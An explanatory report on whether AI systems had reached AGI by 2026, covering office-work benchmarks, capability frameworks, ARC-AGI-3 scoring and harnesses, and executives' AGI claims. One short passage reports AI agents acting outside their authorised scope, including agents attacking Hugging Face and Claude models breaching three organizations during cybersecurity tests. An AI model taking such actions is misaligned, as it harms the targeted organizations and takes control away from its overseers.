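Results for office work vary widely with the task and the grading. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench (office automation). In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents prepare tax work from client records and have to find issues that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6%. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of the time.

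A lower threshold would presumably give much higher pass rates. A first draft that earns 90% of the marks might be good enough if an accountant will check it, but it is less useful if nobody will, because the remaining errors could be anywhere.

Staff at AI companies also still step in often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks overstates what the agents can do alone. The agents might have recovered without help in some cases, but the figure leaves out failed tasks.

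Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, where researchers mostly use models as assistants. The researchers told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

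### Acting on its own conclusions

In 2026, agents under test or in use acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports similar breaches by Anthropic's models. The limits on an agent's actions that protect against planted instructions also help here. An editor can let the agent decide on its own that the ceasefire has collapsed and tell her, but it shouldn't have permission to publish the story, contact officials or trade on the news.

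## Do current AI systems cover the range of human abilities?

To meet the generality condition, the editor's system must also do many things that have nothing to do with the news. Nobody can test a system on everything people can do, so researchers choose which abilities to test, what counts as human level on each, and how to combine the results. Each choice can change whether a system counts as general.

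### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who also devised the five autonomy levels, published the first widely used scheme in 2023. They rate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues disagreed, because a system that attempts any maths problem but often gets it wrong is broad but doesn't perform well enough.

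| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
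| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general AI system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They require it to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but not to have physical abilities. In September 2023, they considered chatbots competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at maths and factual accuracy, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still placed systems of about 2024 at the emerging level on the same scale.

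Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions of AGI. No single person could meet that standard across most skilled tasks, because the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill. A system's Amharic, for example, has to match that of the median Amharic speaker, and its tax advice that of the median tax adviser.

The scheme is also coarse, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. A system that reaches the competent level on 55% of tasks gets the same rating as one that reaches it on 95%. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

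Rating a model from 2026 would require a standard set of tasks, which Morris and colleagues said in 2023 did not yet exist. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or tests, and that these decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scheme. Google DeepMind develops AI models, so it has an interest in the result. The bots that nearly matched professional forecasters might well count as experts at forecasting, but forecasting is only one task.

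### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure numerically whether AI systems cover the range of human abilities. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches the breadth and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. This definition avoids comparing a system with specialists in every field.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognition. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

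| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
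| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the test items are easy for people. In one, the crisps inside a tin have gone mouldy. Mary picks up the tin in the supermarket and walks to the till, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. This tests whether it can keep track of what another person knows. Another item asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign. The AI should say that he never fought one instead of inventing a strategy.

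Both models scored zero on memory storage, which covers questions like what the user discussed with a colleague yesterday. Neither can store such things in its frozen parameters. GPT-5 also lost many points on speed, where it scored only for reading, writing and arithmetic, and on working memory, memory retrieval and vision.

The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions. However, graders may disagree about whether a model has mastered a task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total scores could differ.

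The paper also acknowledges that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. One sample question is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. The answer is 4, but many well-educated adults have forgotten how to find it. An average graduate would therefore score below 100%, perhaps well below, and we would need that score to know how far GPT-5's 57% is from ordinary human ability.

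### No scores for 2026 models

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a total score for any model released in 2026.

The total would probably be higher now. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But GPT-5 already had 9% or 10% in knowledge, reading and maths, so further progress there could add at most one point to its total. Most of the missing 43 points are in domains that academic questions hardly test.

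*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose first author also co-wrote the definition, goes through the missing points one domain at a time. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. GPT-5 also improved at remembering the layout of a space but remained below the human average. The best models of 2025 were barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

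Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, but they thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that scores zero on memory storage can't score above 90% overall, so his forecast depends partly on developers solving at least half of that problem.

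### How an average hides a gap

The total is an average of the ten domains, so strength in one can offset a complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is. He cites evidence that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to be impaired, and compares a mind to an engineered system whose weakest component limits the whole.

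His alternative uses the generalised mean. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where p determines how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches zero, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

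Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 81%, which sounds close to AGI, but its geometric mean is zero because the scores are multiplied together. If the system improves to 10% in the weak domain, the average rises only to 82%, while the geometric mean jumps to 72% and the harmonic mean to 50%.

Fourati recalculated the published scores for several values of p, then averaged the results over the range from −1 to 1. He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues later reported as 57%.

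| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero too, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. With the same replacement, the system with nine scores of 90% would get about 23% instead of zero. With ten domains, making the replacement value a thousand times smaller halves the geometric mean of a system with one zero, so GPT-5 would drop to 8% without any change in its abilities. The 24% in the last row also depends on the replacement value.

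Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for different versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to match an average over ten abilities.

His main point is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

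However, a strict rule against gaps penalizes some gaps too heavily. A deaf woman who got zero for auditory processing and full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% on the ordinary average but zero on the geometric mean, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A person whose only gap was an inability to form new memories would need help with most of daily life, yet any formula that treats all ten domains alike would give her the same score as the deaf woman.

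### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different list and no total score. They did the work at Google DeepMind, and Morris is one of them. Their framework has ten faculties, eight of which they treat as basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
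- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habitual responses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

They would test a system in three stages. First, the system does a broad set of tasks that target particular faculties. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because the layout of a question can raise or lower a score regardless of the system's ability.

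Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults who have finished secondary school. They criticise earlier efforts, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

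Most people would score at or below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be only one in eleven. An AI could therefore have a significant weakness by this standard and still be more evenly capable than most adults.

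Burnell and colleagues published no results for real systems, and their example profiles are hypothetical. They say good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to build such tests.

They also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether tools should count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses web search to make up for unreliable recall, or a very long context to make up for missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness and will fail on jobs that build up information over weeks.

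Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that a model then seems more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that a system with web access can answer history questions without remembering any history. Their partial solution is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

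For the ceasefire job, it makes sense to test the whole system. The editor needs it to find last week's estimate and use it properly, whether the estimate is stored in the model's parameters or in a file. The stricter rule is more useful for finding out what the model itself can learn.

### Does a theory of human differences fit machines?

Both lists draw on research about people, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from studying how people differ. When psychologists give the same tests to many people, nearly all the scores correlate positively, so someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be somewhat better at puzzles. Some groups of tests correlate especially strongly, and psychologists treat each group as measuring a separate ability. These groups describe how people vary, and machines might vary quite differently.

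*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports the most relevant evidence, a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models' scores on 12 tests. As with people, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But when the researchers looked for narrower groups of abilities beneath this general pattern, the four groups they found made no clear sense. The analysis therefore didn't show the human-like division into separate abilities that a list of ten domains depends on.

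Even the general pattern may have a different cause. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that models trained with more computing power score higher. If larger models are better at everything, scores on all the tests will correlate, whatever abilities the tests measure. Many of the 591 models may also be closely related, so they would amount to fewer than 591 independent cases.

A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Khoja and Hiscott describe a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on text descriptions of the puzzles than on the pictures. A low score suggests weak reasoning in a person, but these models were probably reasoning well about shapes they couldn't see properly. In another case, an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic. People would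 hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) takes the objection furthest. It asks whether applying the human theory to language models is a category error, and proposes that scores on such tests will have very little to do with a model's actual performance. This seems too strong for the ten domains, because GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4 on them and was also clearly more useful, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

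Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They don't claim their list is complete, and they say other weightings would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues concede more. They think some parts of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities that don't fit anywhere in their list. Their framework measures what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They also say researchers still have to show how scores on the faculties relate to performance in real jobs.

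These replies work if the list is used as a checklist. People are the standard for AGI, so a list of human abilities is the right place to look for gaps, even if machines' abilities are organised differently. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* similarly accepts that the theory of human abilities can prevent a set of tests from covering only one familiar kind of task.

The objection applies more strongly to conclusions drawn from a few items per ability. People's abilities tend to go together, so one item can represent many others, but a right answer about Mary and the mould shows less about a machine than about a person. Researchers would need many more items for each ability. The single total is even harder to justify, since nothing in the theory implies that memory storage and auditory processing should each count for 10%.

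### The abilities a news monitor needs

The ceasefire job depends most on five of the ten domains: reading and writing, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage and memory retrieval. GPT-5 scored 30 of a possible 50 points on these, or 60%, only slightly above its overall 57%. Leaving out vision and hearing, where it was fairly weak, barely raises its score because the job relies so much on memory.

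It got full marks in reading, one of its best domains. But one sample item asks for a battery's warranty period, which the AI can find in a single document. An AI that answers questions like that correctly could still make the mistakes with conflicting articles that the news audits found.

Models also have more trouble with current knowledge than with general knowledge. Current affairs are a small part of the definition's culture score, which includes a question about who is president of the United States. An AI that monitors the news needs thousands of facts like that and has to look them up.

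Invented facts are more serious. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of very specific facts without web access, and that Claude models gave false answers much less often. Search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the invented quotations in the news audits show.

For this job, the ten-domain score is most misleading on memory storage. An agent can keep notes in files, which improved forecasts in FutureSim, and tracking a single ceasefire takes only a few pages of notes. New memory tests also seem to be moving towards evaluating whole systems. *MemGround* (2026) has models play detective games, and compares GPT-5.2 using only its context window with the same model connected to separate memory software.

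But notes don't fully replace learning. A human analyst who has misread one government's statements several times gradually develops a feel for how that government writes. An agent can write down a rule, but it has to reread it in every session and work out when it applies.

The ten domains leave out some abilities that the editor needs, and Burnell and colleagues include several of them. Under metacognition, they list knowing how confident to be, noticing one's own errors and remembering where a piece of information came from. GPT-5.5 failed at the first of these when it was overconfident in FutureSim. They also list prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a particular event occurs. "Tell me when both governments have confirmed" is a task of this kind, and a timer in the harness can handle much of the remembering.

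Burnell and colleagues say that testing faculties separately can't replace testing the complete system on the job it will do. The editor could replay the archived news of a past war, as FutureSim does, and count the missed events, false alerts and bad estimates. She would have to choose a war that ended after the model's knowledge cutoff.

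## Can current AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks?

A list of abilities mostly covers what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. He argued that skill at any one task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn it and could probably learn many other things, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

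Chollet's formal definition compares how far a system had to generalise with how much help it had. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

GD / (P + E)

where GD is the difficulty of generalising from what the system has seen to what the task demands, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained while learning. If two systems reach the same skill and face the same GD, but one needs ten times as much knowledge and experience, that system scores a tenth as much.

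### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests meant to be hard to prepare for. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a set of 135 small video games that the test-taker plays without being told the rules or the goal.

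An AI system receives each screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions like green meaning "go", and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

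In the public game ls20, the player must get through a maze to a target. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, explains that a symbol elsewhere on the screen must first match the target's colour, shape and rotation, and that the player has limited energy. A newcomer might press a key and see a block move while a row of purple dots gets shorter, which suggests that moves are limited. She might then reach the target and find that the level doesn't end. When she happens to move over another object, the symbol changes, and she may notice that it now looks more like the target. She can then plan a route that passes over the right objects before the dots run out.

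In 2025, ChatGPT described a screenshot of the game ls20 for Sawtell-Rickson. It interpreted three red squares in a corner as window buttons, though they probably show the player's three lives. When shown the screen after one move, it missed some changes and made up others. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes software that helps with this by giving the agent a list of objects and some guesses to check. In one level, the software rated a square as 80% likely to be the player and suggested pressing an arrow key to check.

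### How the score compares AI with people

The score for a completed level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the AI's. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. An AI that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset a lower score on another level, but no game can score above 100%.

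Each level is weighted by its number, so the easy first level counts least. In the game ls20, random moves win the first level about once in 355 tries. The game has seven levels, whose weights add up to 28, so an AI that completes the first three at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/28, or 21%. The overall score is the average over all games.

To set the baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave most of them 90 minutes to try several games. They received about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two people finished every level.

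The baseline for a level is now the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. At launch, it was the second-best player's number, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation changed the baseline because one lucky choice early in a level could set a number that other players had no fair chance of matching.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

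When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these newer models sometimes mistook a game for a different one from their training data, or completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these results come from 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. News coverage of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't seem to include an ARC-AGI-3 score for any of them.

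The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI. Frontier models usually reason privately before each move, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness deleted the oldest of these when the text grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

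The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison isn't fair because the public games are easier. In a reply to OpenAI quoted in the article, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost, but rejects harnesses custom-made for the test.

The foundation now reports results from both the standard harness and one that uses the developer's memory features. The table shows Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

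| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Without reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

One argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model plays under the same conditions and has to decide for itself what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Only this score can be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%. Those who prefer the 99.9% can argue that the human players also remembered their thoughts between moves, and that OpenAI's own products keep a model's reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out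 that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The 99.9% is more relevant to an editor who wants to know what Astra can learn in one session, because she would use it with its memory features on.

### What do people score?

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two people finished each one. This is an easy standard to meet, because a game that only one person in five could finish would still meet it about 62% of the time if ten people tried it.

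In the foundation's records of 342 attempts at the public games, players finished every level in only 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI used the same kind of records to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. The scoring formula gives credit for levels completed in unfinished games, which raises the average above 42%, but it also penalizes slow players. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people "reliably score >90%" but gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the records.

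The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. In the game ls20, 6 of 13 players finished the last level, so the baseline for that level describes a typical successful player. An AI that scores 100% therefore does considerably better than the average person who tried.

The 48% may also understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and a player who was stuck lost only $5 by moving on to the next game. Still, Astra's 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for people, even though Astra played harder games. Opus 5's 30.16% is below it, but people would probably score less than 48% on those harder games.

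With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. However, its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, plus bonuses.

### Did developers buy the skill?

Unlike Chollet's definition, the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for the knowledge a system starts with. It counts only actions in the game, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand without lowering its score.

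The foundation thinks something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using the correct ARC number codes for those colours, which weren't in the prompt. A model can also generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because the private games use mostly different rules from the public ones, and a harness that helps with one game may not help with another. A Duke University harness designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left the model at 0% on the game bp35. Harnesses have since improved so much that AI systems get nearly perfect scores on the public games, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026). *Schema*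 (2026), which presents one such harness, explains that outside researchers generally can't use the other 110 games, so their results can't show whether a harness works on unfamiliar ones.

There is some evidence that Opus 5 benefited from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on. The foundation attributes the improvement to better reasoning, and both explanations could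 be partly right.

Unless the 55 private games leaked, Astra can't have memorised the answers and must have learned the rules while playing. It is unknown how much earlier practice helped. People also draw on earlier experience. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and one took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. Comparisons with something outside the game appeared in 26% of successful human runs and 22% of successful AI runs. The AI systems worked out 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4% for people, which suggests that at least some of the rules were familiar to the AI systems.

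*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises another objection to Chollet's tests in general, which is that they may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The foundation partly agrees. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and after Astra's result it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are far less open-ended than the real world. They cover a narrow range of skills, their goals are fixed, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

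Liu and colleagues observe that many of the games' rules can be understood from immediately visible changes, and they recommend new tests with hidden information, chance and delayed effects. News events such as a ceasefire involve all three. A secret promise between two generals might have no effect until ten weeks later, when many other things could also explain what happened. An agent following a war also has to wait for the next report to check a guess, whereas a player can test one by pressing a key.

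### Learning that lasts

Astra learned each game within one session, and only its notes or retained reasoning held what it had worked out. In one game, for example, it noted the turn number, its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing. If nobody saves this text, Astra will start the same game from scratch the next day. A person would usually remember some of the rules, but ARC-AGI-3 can't measure that difference because it tests only first attempts.

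Lasting learning in the stricter sense changes the model's parameters, as developers do when they train a new version. Test-time training also adjusts parameters, but on a smaller scale, using the examples in the task the model is about to solve. This method produced a score of 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition and contributed to the winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. However, a system can discard these adjustments after each puzzle, so a good score doesn't show that it carries skill from one task to the next.

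The 2026 results for Opus 5 are better evidence about retraining than about learning during a task. If Ning's interpretation is right, Anthropic's training made a lasting improvement that carried over poorly to unfamiliar combinations of rules. None of the ARC-AGI-3 results shows a frontier model updating its own parameters as it works and keeping the benefit. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the ten-domain definition because of a similar failure to retain what it learned.

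Training a model on this week's news can damage what it could do before, because it stores old and new knowledge in the same parameters. Mistakes are also harder to undo in parameters than in notes. If an agent writes a false report of a massacre in its notes, the editor can delete the line, but nobody can easily find and remove the report's effects once it has changed millions of parameters. For covering a ceasefire that lasts three months, a frozen model with good notes is probably the safer choice.

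An agent's notes become harder to use as they build up over several years. An agent that writes 300 words a day will have almost 550,000 after five years. Rereading them all at every hourly check would be very expensive, so the agent has to search them, and it may not think to search for an incident from three years ago that resembles today's. A human analyst who lived through that incident might recognise the similarity at once. Agents may also fail to learn from a record of their mistakes. In FutureSim, agents stayed anchored to bad forecasts despite seeing their scores.

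Each new version of the model solves part of the problem, because it has a later knowledge cutoff and will have learned about much of the war from public reports. But it probably won't have been trained on the editor's private record of which alerts were wrong and why. It may also interpret the old notes differently.

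## Has artificial general intelligence been achieved?

Within three days of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known executives said that AGI was here. Neither gave a test that anyone else could apply. Philosophers, consultants and forecasters have proposed many tests, and current AI systems pass some, fail others, and haven't taken the rest.

### The claims by Brockman and Huang

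Greg Brockman has expressed varying degrees of certainty that AGI has been achieved. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now", but he wasn't sure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The AGI Society, a research organisation, quotes a firmer remark from the same month: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

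In the spring, he had estimated that progress towards AGI was 70 to 80% complete and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World. The closest he came to defining AGI was saying that it would have uneven abilities but manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He also told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail. He would therefore presumably disregard GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage in the ten-domain definition if its notes worked well enough.

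Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rest of his post was about the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Nvidia profits if people believe the claim, which doesn't make it false, but Huang offered nothing else to support it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

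Huang had also claimed in March that AGI had been achieved, that time with a definition. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covers his conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked about an AI that could run a billion-dollar technology company. Huang thought it would be enough for an agent to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

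No AI is known to have passed even this test. The AI-run companies in Andon Labs' experiment with real businesses had all lost money by early December. The test is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a silly app can become a craze and an excellent one can fail.

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a much more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main passages, and their university published a summary by Johnson. The argument has five premises:

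1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It needs breadth (ability in many domains, such as maths, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each).
2. People have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything, masters every field or avoids all mistakes.
3. We attribute intelligence to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
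4. Current language models provide this kind of evidence, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
5. The things that language models lack, such as a body or goals of their own, aren't necessary for intelligence.

If all five premises are true, current language models are generally intelligent. The second premise rules out the common objection that models make things up, because people also have false memories and still count as intelligent.

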